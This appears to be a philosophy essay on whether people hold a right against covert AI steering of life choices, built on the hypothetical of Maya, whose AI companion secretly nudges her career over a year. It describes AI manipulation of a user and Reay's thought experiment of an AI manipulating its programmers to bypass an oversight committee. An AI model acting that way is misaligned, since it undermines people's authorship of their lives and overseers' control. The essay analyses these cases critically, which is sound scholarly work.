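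The philosopher Sophie Gibert uses everyday cases to argue that manipulation isn't wrong in itself. *Manipulation in Work and Play* (Parmer 2024) discusses several of them. A saleswoman shows a customer the suits first so that the sweaters will seem cheap. A basketball player taunts an opponent about playing safe, hoping he will take a bad risk. Gibert thinks neither does anything wrong. In her view, manipulation is wrong only if it influences someone's practical reasoning by means other than giving them additional reasons, and in doing so infringes some other right against interference.

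Parmer defends the opposite view, that manipulation is wrong by default and needs a special justification. He points out that many people object to such tactics in sales and in court. He thinks that where the tactics are acceptable, it is because competitive activities have conventions that serve a shared good, such as an exciting game. He also challenges Gibert's account of a case in which Molly truthfully tells Tom, who is short, that her friend Sue has only dated tall men. She wants Tom to give up on Sue and date Molly instead. Gibert says this wrongs Tom because he has a right not to be misled. Parmer finds it arbitrary to assume that right while denying a right against manipulation.

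Maya's claim to a right doesn't depend on how this disagreement is settled. There is no convention that people who ask for a recipe should expect a contest over their careers, so Parmer's excuse for basketball players doesn't apply to the AI. Gibert could also agree that the AI wronged Maya, if people have a right to settle their own careers without secret interference. But she offers no general theory of which rights against interference people have, so her view leaves open whether they have this one. The case for a duty seems good for choices as large as Maya's, but much weaker for choices about sweaters.

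### If the theatre really was better for her

Suppose the AI was right about Maya. She would have been a worn-out, unhappy doctor by thirty-five, but she thrives in the company, and the AI steered her there for that reason alone. People who agree that covert steering is usually wrong may disagree about this case, depending on why they think it is usually wrong.

Superintelligence would weaken the argument from welfare most. John Stuart Mill thought that society should leave people to run their own lives partly because an ordinary person has "means of knowledge immeasurably surpassing" anyone else's about her own good. Sunstein applied this to manipulators, who usually know too little about the people they influence and often have their own agendas. But he also imagined a manipulator like an idealised parent, who cares only about people's welfare, knows everything he needs to and never makes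 mistakes. He concluded that, on welfare grounds, we should celebrate such a manipulator, unless people find out and hate it. In 2015 he could add that real manipulators are unlikely to be benign or all-knowing. But a superintelligence might well know better than Maya which career would suit her, so only the doubt about its motives would remain.

Someone who cares only about welfare could still support a firm rule against covert steering. Maya can't check whether the AI is benevolent, and others could easily abuse an exception for well-meaning systems. Sunstein also asked why a manipulator who cares about someone doesn't try persuasion instead. In an emergency, there may be a good reason. But Maya's AI talked to her most evenings for a year, so it had plenty of time to tell her that she might be happier on the stage.

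Immanuel Kant's principle that we should never treat people merely as means supports a more reliable objection. The AI would plainly be using Maya if the theatre company were paying for its help. It is less obvious that a benevolent AI uses her, but one of Kant's own examples suggests how it could. A man borrows money on a promise he doesn't intend to keep, and the lender can't agree to the real transaction because he doesn't know what it is. Maya likewise can't agree to the AI's plan or refuse it, even if the plan is for her benefit. A surprise party also gives the guest of honour no chance to agree, so a Kantian needs to explain why parties are different. Perhaps it is enough that most people would accept the practice of throwing surprise parties, and that a party doesn't interfere with the rest of the guest's life.

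Joel Feinberg's account of autonomy gives the strongest protection. In *Harm to Self* (1986), he compared a person's authority over her own life to a nation's sovereignty over its territory. A country that invades its neighbour can't excuse itself by governing well, and on this view the AI can't excuse itself by pointing to Maya's happiness. The comparison is less helpful for deciding which kinds of influence violate a person's authority. A state may show its films abroad without violating anyone's sovereignty. If it secretly funds a political party there, many people would say it has violated that country's sovereignty, even if the party governs well. Maya's case is more like the secret funding, but the analogy relies on our already thinking that secrecy matters.

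Raz's view gives a more qualified answer. He thought that autonomy is valuable when people use it to pursue worthwhile things, and he based rights on interests, so a large enough gain could in principle outweigh Maya's loss of authorship. But he also thought that manipulation has come to express contempt for people. If he was right, steering Maya insults her even when it turns out well.

Theories of rights divide in a similar way. In an abstract for a seminar at Stockholm University, Peter Vallentyne contrasts the view that intruding on someone without her consent infringes her rights with the view that it does so only if it goes against her interests. The AI infringed Maya's rights on the first view but not on the second. Vallentyne defends a hybrid that also considers what the person would have consented to. To apply it to Maya, we would have to decide whether to ask her before or after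 the AI changed her. Akhlaghi addressed a related problem, about whose interests count, by assigning the right he defends to the person who faces the choice, at the time she faces it. That seems sensible here too, since otherwise the AI could make its influence permissible by changing Maya into someone who would consent to it.

### Paternalism

A benevolent AI that steers Maya is acting paternalistically. Paternalism means interfering with a person's choices, without their consent, for their own good, as seatbelt laws do. The philosopher Seana Shiffrin has argued that people often resent paternalism because someone else's judgement has replaced their own. That objection applies to the AI even though it forces nothing on Maya. It replaces her judgement more thoroughly than a seatbelt law would, because a driver who buckles up under protest still keeps her own opinion of seatbelts.

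Feinberg distinguished soft paternalism from hard paternalism. Soft paternalists interfere with a dangerous choice only when it isn't really voluntary, for instance because the person is drunk or misinformed, or to find out whether it is voluntary. In Mill's classic example, a man is about to cross a bridge without knowing that it is unsafe. If there is no time to warn him, a passer-by may grab him, because he doesn't want to fall into the river. Hard paternalists would also restrain a man who knew the risk and wanted to cross anyway. If Maya doesn't realise how tired junior doctors get, a soft paternalist has a reason to tell her, but not to send her to a play.

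Some paternalists aim only to help people get what they already want. A smoker who is desperate to quit, for example, may be grateful for any trick that works. That aim can't justify what Maya's AI does, because she hasn't decided what she wants. The AI is settling which aims she will have, rather than correcting a mistake in how she pursues them.

The best case for paternalism gives good reasons to influence people, but it doesn't show that anyone needs to do so covertly. Shafir argued that misplaced respect for autonomy holds back people with good intentions and leaves everyone at the mercy of people with worse ones. He wanted the well-intentioned to be more willing to "manipulate for the good". Sunstein similarly argued that, after advertisers had spent years showing happy, attractive smokers, frightening pictures on cigarette packets might save many people whom plain facts wouldn't reach.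 Those pictures work openly, so a smoker who resents them can complain to the government that required them.

Opponents of paternalism say that people have a right to make their own mistakes. Sunstein suggests in his 2025 book *Manipulation* that people may learn from their errors and may be entitled to write their own life stories. The philosopher Jeremy Waldron has asked what happens to people's self-respect when others manipulate many of their choices, even if the manipulators are right about what is best.

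Respecting this right will sometimes leave people worse off, and anyone who defends it should accept that. If the AI had openly recommended the theatre, Maya might have ignored the advice and gone to medical school. The mistake would then have been her own, but that might be little comfort after ten years of night shifts. Such outcomes are easier to accept because open advice would often have worked, and because a person who has chosen badly can usually still change course, but they are much harder to accept when a life is at stake.

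### Sunstein's right not to be manipulated

Sunstein's book proposes a right close to the one Maya needs. He doubts that any single definition covers all manipulation, but the book's opening chapter, *Defining Manipulation* (2025), describes manipulation as influence that "does not respect its victim's capacity for reflective and deliberative choice". Ten years earlier, he defined it as influence that doesn't *sufficiently engage or appeal to* that capacity. The change matters for Maya because the AI spent a year engaging her capacity to reflect, so by the older wording it may not have manipulated her. It is much less clear that the AI respected that capacity, and Sunstein now says that covert influence does not respect it.

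Sunstein's *Evaluating Manipulation* (2025) gives two reasons why manipulation is wrong. The Kantian reason is that it deprives people of agency, insults their dignity and fails to respect their autonomy. The welfare reason is that it replaces the choices of people who probably know their own situation with those of outsiders who probably don't. He thinks that Kantians and people who care only about welfare should therefore agree that manipulation is wrong. They may agree about credit card companies, but the agreement depends on the outsiders' ignorance. Maya's AI is benevolent and well informed, and Sunstein's 2015 article had already concluded that highly manipulative acts by someone like that are acceptable on welfare grounds but objectionable on grounds of autonomy and dignity.

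Sunstein (2025), in *The Right Not To Be Manipulated*, argues that it is time to recognise a moral right not to be manipulated, but worries that a general legal right would be too vague and cover too much. He would start by banning the worst practices, such as hidden terms and automatic enrolment in programmes that take people's money and time, on the grounds that some manipulators are in effect thieves. In a Guardian article, *Why we need a right not to be manipulated* (2025), he compares the proposal to the right to privacy. Two American lawyers put that right forward in 1890 without being entirely clear about what it covered, and lawmakers and judges worked out the details later.

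Maya could probably invoke the moral right, but the legal one would give her little help, because the AI took no money from her and she enjoyed the time she spent. Sunstein opens his book with a 2012 experiment in which Facebook altered the feeds of 689,003 people for a week. Those who saw fewer positive posts then wrote fewer themselves. Many people found this alarming, but Facebook took nothing from the users that a court would recognise as stolen. The comparison with theft works well for subscriptions but poorly for influence over what people feel or want.

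Some critics find the proposal too vague. Hall, in *Eating cake*, a review for the Morning Star, a British socialist newspaper, complained that the opening chapters never reach a final definition of manipulation. In earlier work, Sunstein himself doubted that manipulation is a single concept that can be defined exactly. *On the concept of political manipulation* disagrees, arguing that political thought needs such a concept because liberals have concentrated on coercion and neglected other ways of undermining people's agency. However, a right can be useful before anyone has defined it exactly, as privacy was, if there are clear cases to start from.

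A more serious problem is that the clear cases are so narrow. Hall objected that Sunstein considers manipulation only from a consumer's position and ignores propaganda, lobbying, and the rent and bills that leave many people with little choice. The economist Tyler Cowen made a different point in *Cass Sunstein on Liberalism and Rights in the Age of AI* (2025), an episode of his podcast. When Sunstein gave the example of a contract term that is technically visible but hard to find, Cowen said this was simply fraud, and Sunstein answered that it was "almost like fraud". If Cowen is right, the legal right adds little in the cases where it is clearest. It would add much more in a case like Maya's, but Sunstein has good reason to be cautious there, since a law against influencing people's aims could easily apply to novelists and campaigners.

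### Parents, teachers and friends

Maya's aunt loves the theatre. She gives Maya tickets and tells her stories about actors she has known, leaving out those who gave up acting. If the AI violated a right against covert influence, the aunt may seem to have violated it too, along with most parents and teachers. That implication would be a good reason to doubt that the right exists.

Akhlaghi extends the right to make one's own decisions further than most people would. In one example, Siavash is thinking of leaving a well-paid job in the city to become a schoolteacher, and his best friend Shireen wonders whether to try to stop him. Akhlaghi thinks that even rational persuasion can infringe Siavash's right to decide for himself, although according to a summary by Christ's College, Cambridge, he allows some advice that people ask for, such as factual information. It is hard to believe that Shireen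 needs a special justification for telling her best friend that he might miss the money. Siavash can weigh what she says and ignore it, and a right against covert influence would not stop her from saying it.

The aunt is not entirely open, since she leaves things out. But Maya knows that her aunt is stage-struck and can allow for that, just as people reading a car advertisement can allow for the company's wish to sell cars. Maya has no similar knowledge that would help her allow for a recipe's influence.

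Their purposes are harder to tell apart. A good teacher steers her pupils so that they eventually judge well without her, and she may be pleased when they disagree with her. Maya's AI steers toward one particular result, but so does the aunt, and a developer could instead build an AI to improve Maya's judgement. Steering is easier to justify when its purpose is good, but it can still be covert.

Family members also influence each other. Maya can tell her aunt that the stories are getting tiresome, or persuade her that medicine would be better. The AI responds to Maya more closely than her aunt ever could, but it uses what she tells it to choose more effective remarks for the same goal, which she has no say in.

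The aunt also competes with other people for influence over Maya. Perhaps Maya's father wants a doctor in the family, and a former biology teacher still sends her articles. Each limits how much the others can sway her. The AI has the same competitors, but it can predict what they will do. If it expects her father to praise medicine on Friday, it can suggest the play for Saturday.

Finally, Maya can get away from her aunt by skipping Sunday lunch. Small children can't leave their parents, which is one reason people expect parents to prepare them for independence. Maya could stop talking to the AI even more easily, but she has no reason to as long as she thinks it is only helping her plan weekends and cook.

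Some people would do as badly as the AI in this comparison. Sunstein imagined someone who studies the psychology of influence to get all her friends to do what she wants, which he thought was inconsistent with friendship. A mother who secretly arranged her grown-up daughter's friendships, holidays and job offers would be worse. Most people would say she had wronged her daughter, however much she loved her. The right therefore holds against people as well as machines, though people seldom have the foresight to violate it as thoroughly as Maya's AI does.

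### What the right would contain

A defensible version of the right might forbid covertly steering a person's choice about something that is hers to decide and will do much to shape her life, unless she has agreed to the influence or something weightier justifies it. This would cover careers, marriages and religious beliefs, but not surprise parties or where a canteen puts the salad. The right has to apply to whole plans as well as single remarks, because a year of film recommendations all chosen for one purpose is significant even though each one is trivial.

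Anyone who can direct their own life would hold the right. Sunstein thinks that young children and people with dementia have a weaker objection to manipulation, though their dignity still limits it. Everybody, including relatives, would have a duty to respect the right. In Maya's case, the duty would fall on the developer who trained the AI to steer people, the company that runs it, anyone who paid for the result, and the AI itself if an AI can have duties. Her complaint would be about what they did. This differs from a complaint about domination, which is unchecked power over someone and which some philosophers think wrongs her even if it is never used. A moral right doesn't settle how far the law should protect freedom of thought.

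Being open with people would usually fulfil the duty, but not if they still couldn't weigh the influence or avoid it. Sunstein points out that cinemas couldn't make subliminal advertising acceptable by announcing it, because the audience still couldn't resist it.

Maya could also waive the right. Suppose she had said to the AI in January, "Steer me towards fitness, and don't tell me how." Sunstein's example is an alcoholic who asks his wife to use any technique she can think of, including manipulation, to help him stop drinking. He thinks such consent answers the objections from both autonomy and welfare. Maya would still be using her authority over her life when she made the request. The AI could then choose a town with a steep hill or a recipe with more lentils, and she would have no grounds to complain about the secrecy.

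Her permission would have limits. It wouldn't allow the AI to recommend a walking club because its members are mostly actors. It would count for little if the AI had spent December getting her to ask. A sentence buried in the terms of service wouldn't be enough, since she would probably never have read it. She should also be able to change her mind. People can sometimes bind themselves in advance, as Ulysses did when he had his sailors tie him to the mast and told them to ignore his later orders. But he knew exactly which temptation he was guarding against, and it lasted only until the ship had passed the Sirens. If the AI made sure Maya never wanted to withdraw her permission, it would go far beyond what she had agreed to.

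Sunstein allows consent to be implicit when a manipulator has good reason to believe that the person would agree if asked, but he recommends asking if the belief might be wrong. An AI that predicts people extremely well should still ask, at least about large decisions, even if its predictions are hardly ever wrong. If an official could predict perfectly how Maya would vote, he still wouldn't be entitled to fill in her ballot, because the decision is hers to make and predicting it correctly doesn't make it for her. A majority can't give permission on her behalf either. Sunstein argues that the objection to manipulation belongs to individuals, so manipulating someone isn't justified just because most other people want to do it.

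Other considerations can override the right even when the person hasn't consented. If someone is about to kill himself, a friend may keep him talking about football until help arrives, without saying why. The friend can answer Sunstein's question about why he doesn't use persuasion by saying that there may be no time for it. A hostage negotiator may play on a kidnapper's vanity to get him to surrender. Parmer would say that the kidnapper has forfeited his protection, so nobody needs to apologise to him afterwards. The suicidal man hasn't forfeited anything, so his friend should probably explain himself once the danger is over.

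Nothing like this applies to Maya. A shortage of actors or doctors wouldn't justify steering her towards either profession, since a government that needs more doctors can advertise for them or pay them more. The AI's best reason for steering her is that she would be happier in the theatre, but it could have told her that instead.

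## Can an agent that foresees its effects avoid steering people?

Maya's AI could have told her that she might be happier in the theatre, but it would also have foreseen what she would do after hearing that. Suppose she asks it what to cook. It predicts that if it suggests the stew, she will invite her friend and lean a little more towards the theatre. If it suggests an omelette, she will eat alone, read an article from her old biology teacher and lean a little more towards medicine. If it says nothing, she will ring her father, who will talk about medicine. The AI has to do one of these things and knows what each would lead to, so whatever it does, it seems to be choosing her future.

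Some people conclude that anyone who can reliably predict how others will respond can't help manipulating them. If so, a superintelligence could never respect a right against covert steering. Either it would wrong everyone it talked to, or nobody would have grounds to complain about being steered, since it makes little sense to blame an agent for failing to do the impossible.

The argument came up in the discussion of *What should a friendly AI do, in this situation?*, a thought experiment that Douglas Reay posted on the internet forum LessWrong. An AI called Albert, which wants to be open with its programmers, learns that a rival AI is improving quickly and thinks the programmers should let Albert improve faster too. It prepares an accurate, neutral presentation, but predicts that they will wait for an oversight committee, as their contract requires. It then prepares a second presentation,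 which it predicts will work, with phrases that recall horror films they have seen and arguments that exploit their poor grasp of exponential growth. Because Albert now knows what both presentations lead to, even showing the neutral one, as most people would probably want, means deciding that the programmers will wait for the committee.

One commenter thought a friendly AI should never run such simulations. Another answered that it has to, because otherwise it couldn't know whether being truthful would lead to disaster. The argument wouldn't apply to an AI that stayed ignorant of its effects, since it can't choose an outcome it hasn't foreseen. But we don't excuse a doctor who avoids finding out whether two drugs interact. An AI also needs some idea of how people will take its words just to avoid confusing them.

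The argument has a gap. So far we know only that the AI knows where its words will lead when it chooses them, but it steers Maya only if it chooses them *because of* where they will lead. This difference matters more if trivial remarks can add up to a large effect, though it may seem too fine to matter when the subject is stew.

### How small effects add up

A calculation with invented numbers shows how they could. Suppose Maya starts with a 50% chance of choosing medicine, and this time the AI's remarks favour medicine. Each chat adds 0.1 to the log-odds, the natural logarithm of the chance that she chooses medicine divided by the chance that she doesn't. At 50% the odds are 1 to 1 and the log-odds are 0. Adding 0.1 multiplies the odds by about 1.105, so the first chat raises her chance to about 52.5%. After *n* chats, her chance of choosing medicine is 1/(1 + e^(−0.1*n*)).

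| Chats | Odds of medicine | Chance of medicine |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 to 1 | 50% |
| 1 | 1.1 to 1 | 52.5% |
| 10 | 2.7 to 1 | 73% |
| 20 | 7.4 to 1 | 88% |
| 30 | 20 to 1 | 95% |

Nobody would notice the effect of the first chat. A researcher would normally need more than 6,000 people in each of two groups to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference between 50% and 52.5%, and Maya is only one person. Yet after a month of daily chats, she has only about a 5% chance of choosing the theatre.

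The calculation assumes that every chat has the same effect and that the effects add together and last, which probably isn't true of real conversations. If a tenth of the accumulated effect wears off before each new chat, the log-odds never rise above 1, so her chance of choosing medicine never passes 73%, however long the AI goes on. A fifth film about doctors may do less than the first, or even put her off. But one remark might also make later ones more powerful, for instance by getting her to volunteer at a hospital. Someone who started with a 1% chance of choosing medicine would reach only about 17% after thirty chats, so a determined person would usually keep their plans despite remarks that would nearly settle an undecided person's career.

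The remarks also have to push in the same direction. Suppose an AI with no plan for Maya's career makes thirty remarks, each equally likely to add or subtract 0.1. Most of the pushes cancel out, and she ends up between 40% and 60% nearly two times in three. Over a whole year, even aimless remarks could move her a long way, but of a thousand people like her, about as many would move towards the theatre as towards medicine. If the AI chose every remark to favour medicine, all thousand would move towards it.

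### A gift of $250

The size of each push is therefore a poor guide to how much an AI is interfering. Yudkowsky (2009) made a similar point about money in *Free to Optimize*. He worried that a helper far more intelligent than any human could break the link between what people choose and what happens to them.

In Yudkowsky's example, an AI wants a man to have at least $1,000,000. It foresees that he will earn $999,750 on his own, so it gives him $250. In dollar terms, he made 99.975% of the money himself. But if he had been going to earn nothing, the AI would have foreseen that too and given him the full million. Suppose the AI instead gives him $1,000,000 outright and leaves the rest to him. He earns the same $999,750 and ends up with $1,999,750. On the view Yudkowsky seems to favour, the AI has interfered less in this second case, even though it has given him 4,000 times as much.

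The reason involves counterfactual dependence. One thing depends on another in this way if it would have been different had the other been different.

| He earns | Total if the AI tops him up to $1,000,000 | Total if the AI gives him $1,000,000 outright |
|---|---|---|
| $0 | $1,000,000 | $1,000,000 |
| $500,000 | $1,000,000 | $1,500,000 |
| $999,750 | $1,000,000 | $1,999,750 |
| $1,200,000 | $1,200,000 | $2,200,000 |

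If the AI tops him up to a million dollars, he ends up with the same total whatever he earns below that, but if it gives him a fixed sum, every dollar he earns adds to his total.

Someone might object that even the man with $250 depends on his own work, because the AI has given him the money and gone, and $250 is all he will have if he stops working now. But the AI would never have given $250 to a man who was about to stop working. Newcomb's problem, a puzzle in decision theory, raises a similar disagreement about how to choose when someone has already predicted your choice and acted on the prediction. Both statements about the man are true, but the first takes the gift as fixed and the second takes the AI's policy as fixed. Holding the policy fixed seems better for judging how much control the AI has, because the AI chose the size of the gift in response to what he was going to do.

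Yudkowsky added that an AI might give the man $1,000,000 because it wants him to have exactly $1,999,750 and has foreseen what he will earn. This AI gives the same gift as the generous one, but it has fixed his total in advance. Yudkowsky argued that this difference can matter because people care how some outcomes come about and not others. He wouldn't mind whether he or an AI cured cancer, but it can matter to someone that they made their own fortune. One commenter suggested a simpler explanation, that we care what the AI would have done if the man had worked more or less hard. On this view, the two AIs differ in how they would behave, so we don't need to refer to their private reasoning.

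Another commenter pointed out that a man who earns his million has a very different life from one who receives it without working for it. So an AI that fixes one fact about someone's future may leave a great deal open, and how much it interferes depends on how much that fact matters to that person.

Maya's AI resembles the one that hands over $250. Each suggestion was small, but if she had hated the play, the AI would have tried something else, so her reactions changed the AI's steps more than the outcome. Her case is worse than the man's in one way, because her AI gets its result by changing what she wants, which the AI that tops up his money doesn't need to do to him.

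Yudkowsky's tentative solution was for a superintelligence to improve the rules people live under instead of meddling in their individual lives. He got the idea from courts, which follow precedent partly so that people can predict the law and plan around it. Gravity doesn't adapt to anyone's needs, so people don't pray to it to spare their aeroplanes, but they can learn how it works and use it. They could use better rules in the same way if those were stable and easy enough to understand. One commenter compared this to unemployment benefit, saying he would much rather have fixed conditions than an official who decides how much he deserves or tries to improve him. Another noted that F. A. Hayek had already made the case for predictable law.

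In Maya's case, the AI might follow a published rule of listing every event within an hour's journey, nearest first. She could learn how the list works and allow for it. The list might still affect her career, and an AI with enough foresight would know how. But one rule for a million users gives the AI much less control over each of them than making a separate remark to each user every evening. The developer could also fix the rule before knowing who would use it, so that nobody could choose it for its effect on Maya. However, a fixed rule takes no account of what she needs. A list sorted by distance is little use to someone who wants cheering up after a funeral, and much of the AI's value to Maya comes from the attention it pays to her.

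### Is a predicted decision still Maya's?

Nesov (2024), in *Superintelligence Can't Solve the Problem of Deciding What You'll Do*, argued that prediction alone doesn't take people's decisions away from them, though the money example might suggest that it does. Everything people do already obeys the laws of physics, and they still decide what to do. If a superintelligence simulates Maya and learns before she does that she will choose medicine, she still makes the decision, because the simulation's result depends on what she would choose. Nesov compared this to a compiler, a program that turns a programmer's code into instructions for a machine. The machine's behaviour still depends on what the programmer's code means, even if someone has deleted the original code.

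Suppose the AI showed Maya a proof that she will choose medicine. Nesov's answer was that she can ignore the proof and choose the theatre, in which case it was never correct. The proof would be the reason for her choice only if she were someone who does whatever such proofs predict, which he thought was no way to live. A commenter explained the difficulty by treating a person as a function that turns inputs into actions. The AI may know that Maya will choose medicine if it says nothing, but telling her changes one of the inputs, so the prediction may no longer hold. If she always does the opposite of what the AI announces, no announced prediction about her choice can be right. Most people aren't that contrary, and another commenter thought a superintelligence could search for a prediction that would come true once the person had heard it. "You'll enjoy this play" might be such a prediction.

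However, the AI doesn't have to announce anything. If it can predict how Maya's choice depends on what she hears, work backwards from the choice it wants and control enough of what she hears, it can determine what she chooses. One of Nesov's critics compared this to boiling a kettle. Someone who lights the gas doesn't direct each movement of the water, but they plainly control whether it boils.

Nesov replied that when manipulation is strong enough, "you" are no longer there to decide, so the result isn't your decision. Another commenter asked what exactly had gone missing, since a man who parrots a cult leader can stop one day and be himself again. Nesov's reply fits brain surgery better than a year of film recommendations, because Maya decides in her usual way throughout. The AI gets its result by knowing how she decides.

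Nesov is probably right that a prediction leaves Maya's decision with her, but the kettle comparison shows that somebody else can still arrange what she decides. The AI does this by using its predictions to choose what she hears. If it could predict her perfectly but never used its predictions that way, it is hard to see what she would have lost.

### Foreseeing an effect and choosing words for it

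Ethicists have long distinguished between what people intend and what they merely foresee. According to the doctrine of double effect, it is sometimes permissible to cause a harm as a side effect of doing good when it would be wrong to cause the same harm as a means to that good. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Doctrine of Double Effect* traces the idea to Thomas Aquinas, who thought someone may kill an attacker in self-defence if he intends only to save his own life and uses no more force than he needs. The usual example compares two bomber pilots. One attacks a military target and foresees that civilians will die, while the other kills civilians to weaken the enemy's resolve. Many people think only the second pilot acts wrongly, even if both kill the same number.

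An AI could likewise choose its remarks by relevance or by outcome. If it chooses by relevance, it suggests the stew because Maya asked for something warm that would use up her carrots. It foresees that she will invite her friend and move closer to the theatre, but that doesn't affect its choice. If it chooses by outcome, it gives her the same recipe in order to get her to move closer to the theatre.

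*The Reasons that Agents Act* (Ward, MacDermott et al., 2024) offers a way to tell such agents apart. Roughly, an agent intended an outcome if a different action would have been just as good for the agent had it also been certain to produce that outcome. In one example, Bob sets fire to his garage for the insurance money and destroys Alice's car as well. He intended to get the money, because he would no longer want to burn the garage if he were going to get the money anyway. He didn't intend to destroy the car, since he would still want to start the fire even if Alice were going to lose her car anyway.

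Suppose Maya were certain to join the theatre company whatever she ate. An AI that goes by relevance would still prefer the stew because of the carrots, but an AI that cares only about the theatre would no longer have any reason to prefer it to an omelette. An agent also intends the means to its goal. In another of the paper's examples, a robot that fetches coffee also intends to get the beans. Maya's AI likewise intends the dinner with her friend. Ward and colleagues also show that if an agent adapts well enough to changes in its situation, its behaviour alone reveals what it intends.

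But relevance alone rarely determines what to say. Maya's AI had a dozen suitable towns to choose from, and it used the theatre to break the tie. Ward and colleagues describe a recommender system with similar freedom. It scores a point whenever someone watches what it shows, and it does equally well by matching people's tastes or by showing them something addictive, so its goal gives it no reason to prefer the helpful method.

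To avoid steering Maya, an AI needs a neutral way to break ties, such as drawing lots or giving her the whole list. Drawing lots works only if the AI sticks to the result. If it draws a town, foresees that the visit will lead her towards medicine and draws again, it is still choosing by outcome.

An AI that goes by relevance still has aims. In *Dreams of Friendliness*, Yudkowsky observed that someone who glances at a watch and says "7:30" doesn't feel as if they are pursuing a goal, though they wanted to answer the question and used a good deal of skill to do it. An AI likewise has to aim at a relevant answer, but Maya asked for that result.

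The prediction argument therefore fails as it stands, because an AI can know where all its remarks lead without choosing any of them for that reason. But that doesn't mean the AI may ignore what it foresees. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy stresses that a harm isn't excused just because it was foreseen and not intended. The good effect must be important enough to compensate for the harm, and plausible versions of the doctrine of double effect also require people to look for less harmful alternatives. A doctor can't justify treating kidney stones with a lethal dose of morphine by saying that she intended only to relieve the pain. A comment in another LessWrong discussion, *What exactly is the difference between a "tool" and an "agent"*, points out that a calculator will answer 4 when someone asks for 2 + 2, even if that answer would drive them to suicide. Hardly anyone would want a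 companion that indifferent to its effects.

A decent AI therefore has to pay some attention to where its remarks lead. This concedes less to the prediction argument than it may seem, because avoiding serious harm usually rules out only a few remarks, whereas aiming to steer Maya towards the theatre would give the AI a preference about what to say every evening. The AI can also deal with many harms openly. If it foresees that a film about a dying father will upset Maya badly, it can tell her what the film is about and let her decide. The exception for serious harm has to be narrow, because an AI that counted every less-than-ideal career as a serious harm would be steering people all the time.

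Some harmful influence doesn't count as intended under this test but still seems worse than an ordinary side effect. Suppose a developer trains the AI to keep Maya chatting for as long as possible. Talking about the theatre works best, and she drifts away from medicine, though her loss of interest in medicine does nothing to keep her chatting. The philosopher Warren Quinn thought harm needs more justification when it comes from deliberately involving people in something to further one's own purposes, even if the harm itself doesn't serve those purposes. His version of the doctrine would make it harder for the developer to dismiss the change in Maya's career as a mere side effect.

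People may also judge intentions unfairly. Joshua Knobe found that people are more likely to call a result intentional when they disapprove of it. Maya's father, who wanted a doctor in the family, may be too quick to assume the AI meant her to give up medicine, while her aunt may be too quick to call it a coincidence.

### Can a good explainer ignore what people conclude?

In *Empowerment, corrigibility, etc. are simple abstractions (of a messed-up ontology)*, Byrnes (2026) reviewed ways to define manipulation and considered the idea that an AI should give people relevant information without caring what they end up wanting. He saw a lot of merit in the idea but rejected it. Byrnes, who works on making brain-like AI safe, thinks the most important use of advanced AI will be to discover important truths, especially about AI safety, and explain them to people. Some of these truths will be new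 and unintuitive, and an AI that doesn't care what its listeners end up believing won't explain them well. He wants an AI like a "disagreeable nerd" who notices when people are confused and keeps looking for a better way to correct their misunderstanding. Such an AI would choose its words for their effect on people's beliefs, and changing what people believe often changes what they want.

Suppose Maya asks an AI what it is like to be a junior doctor, and she wrongly believes that new doctors can always work wherever they like. If the AI recites the rules and moves on while she still believes this, it hasn't helped her much. A good explainer would notice the mistake, try an example and check that she had understood. It would then be steering her, because it would be choosing its words for their effect on her beliefs. She may also want to be a doctor less once she realises that she might have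 to move away from her friends.

Byrnes is right that a good explainer can't avoid all steering. But this steering is not covert, because Maya asked about junior doctors and can see that the AI is trying to help her understand the answer. It threatens her right to choose her own career only if the AI can't try to help her understand without also trying to lead her to a conclusion about what she should do.

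A commenter on Byrnes's post thought these aims could be separated. The AI would make sure people fully understood its evidence and arguments. If they then dismissed the arguments because of an earlier belief or bias, the AI wouldn't try to get around it. For example, it could ask Maya to describe a week of night shifts or to give the best case for each career. It would then correct any mistakes without trying to change which career she prefers.

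This works well when a decision depends on how someone weighs the facts. Two people can know everything about night shifts and choose differently because one of them cares more about sleep. It doesn't work when understanding the reasons means accepting the conclusion. Nobody can fully understand the proof that there are infinitely many prime numbers and still think there might be a largest one. An AI that explains the proof is aiming at a conclusion, but this seems harmless because the listener can check every step. Byrnes is mainly concerned with questions in between, such as whether a plan for building AI is safe. People can't check every step of a long argument, so an AI that wanted them to approve the plan could pass off persuasion as explanation.

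Honest teaching can also steer people through the choice of what to teach. An AI might explain night shifts perfectly but never mention how hard it is for actors to find work. Another of Byrnes's commenters suggested limiting an AI to influencing beliefs about the question it was asked, without considering what those beliefs might lead to later. It could sometimes raise other matters, but only openly and with arguments that people can follow. The commenter accepted that this would make an AI less useful in some ways. In Maya's case the loss seems small, since the AI could still tell her that she ought to look into actors' pay.

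Byrnes also thinks, more generally, that the better an AI can model someone, the less sense it makes to ask whether it is manipulating them, because it will see even their deepest desires as products of circumstances that it could change. He adds that people who learn to influence others usually take advantage of it and think of what they do as counsel or inspiration, and he thinks an AI with a strong goal might do the same. The second worry seems better founded than the first. A father who knows exactly which tone of voice will make his daughter give in can still tell whether he is using it. But he may well persuade himself that he was only being firm, which is a good reason not to rely on an AI's own account of its aims.

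One way to check for steering without relying on the AI's word is to see whether the result depends on the listener. In an example from the comments, an AI wants everyone to like pink ponies. It will find an argument that works on each person, so we can predict the result without knowing who is listening. We would usually have to know something about the person to predict the result of honest advice. A developer could let Maya's AI talk to a thousand simulated people who are undecided between the theatre and medicine. If nearly all of them chose the theatre, including the ones with stage fright, the AI would probably be steering them.

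The commenter saw two difficulties with this test. Good advice will sometimes lead everyone to the same conclusion because only one answer is right. An AI could also work out each person's values at the start, then select facts that guide them to whatever fits those values. A benevolent AI that secretly steered all thousand people into the careers that suited them best would get varied results, so it would pass the test even though it had chosen every career. To catch it, we would also have to vary how people respond along the way, much as Yudkowsky asked what would have happened if the man had earned less. Suppose Maya hears the full case for both careers, shows that she understands it and says she would still rather be a doctor. An AI that aimed only to help her understand would stop there, but one that aimed to get her into the theatre would look for another way to steer her.

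## What is the standing of a person whose beliefs were shaped?

Suppose the AI successfully steered Maya towards medicine. At 34 she is a contented hospital doctor who likes her patients and seldom thinks about the theatre. Then a former employee of the developer sends her the AI's records, and she reads why it suggested each film, town and recipe in the year she chose medicine. Her father says this changes nothing, because she is obviously happy. The friend who wanted her in the theatre company says that the woman who chose medicine was never really Maya.

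Both of them are judging several things at once. Maya might matter morally as much as ever but have had less control over her life than she thought. She might deserve blame for something she did under the AI's influence, even if her approval of that influence counts for little.

### Does she count for less?

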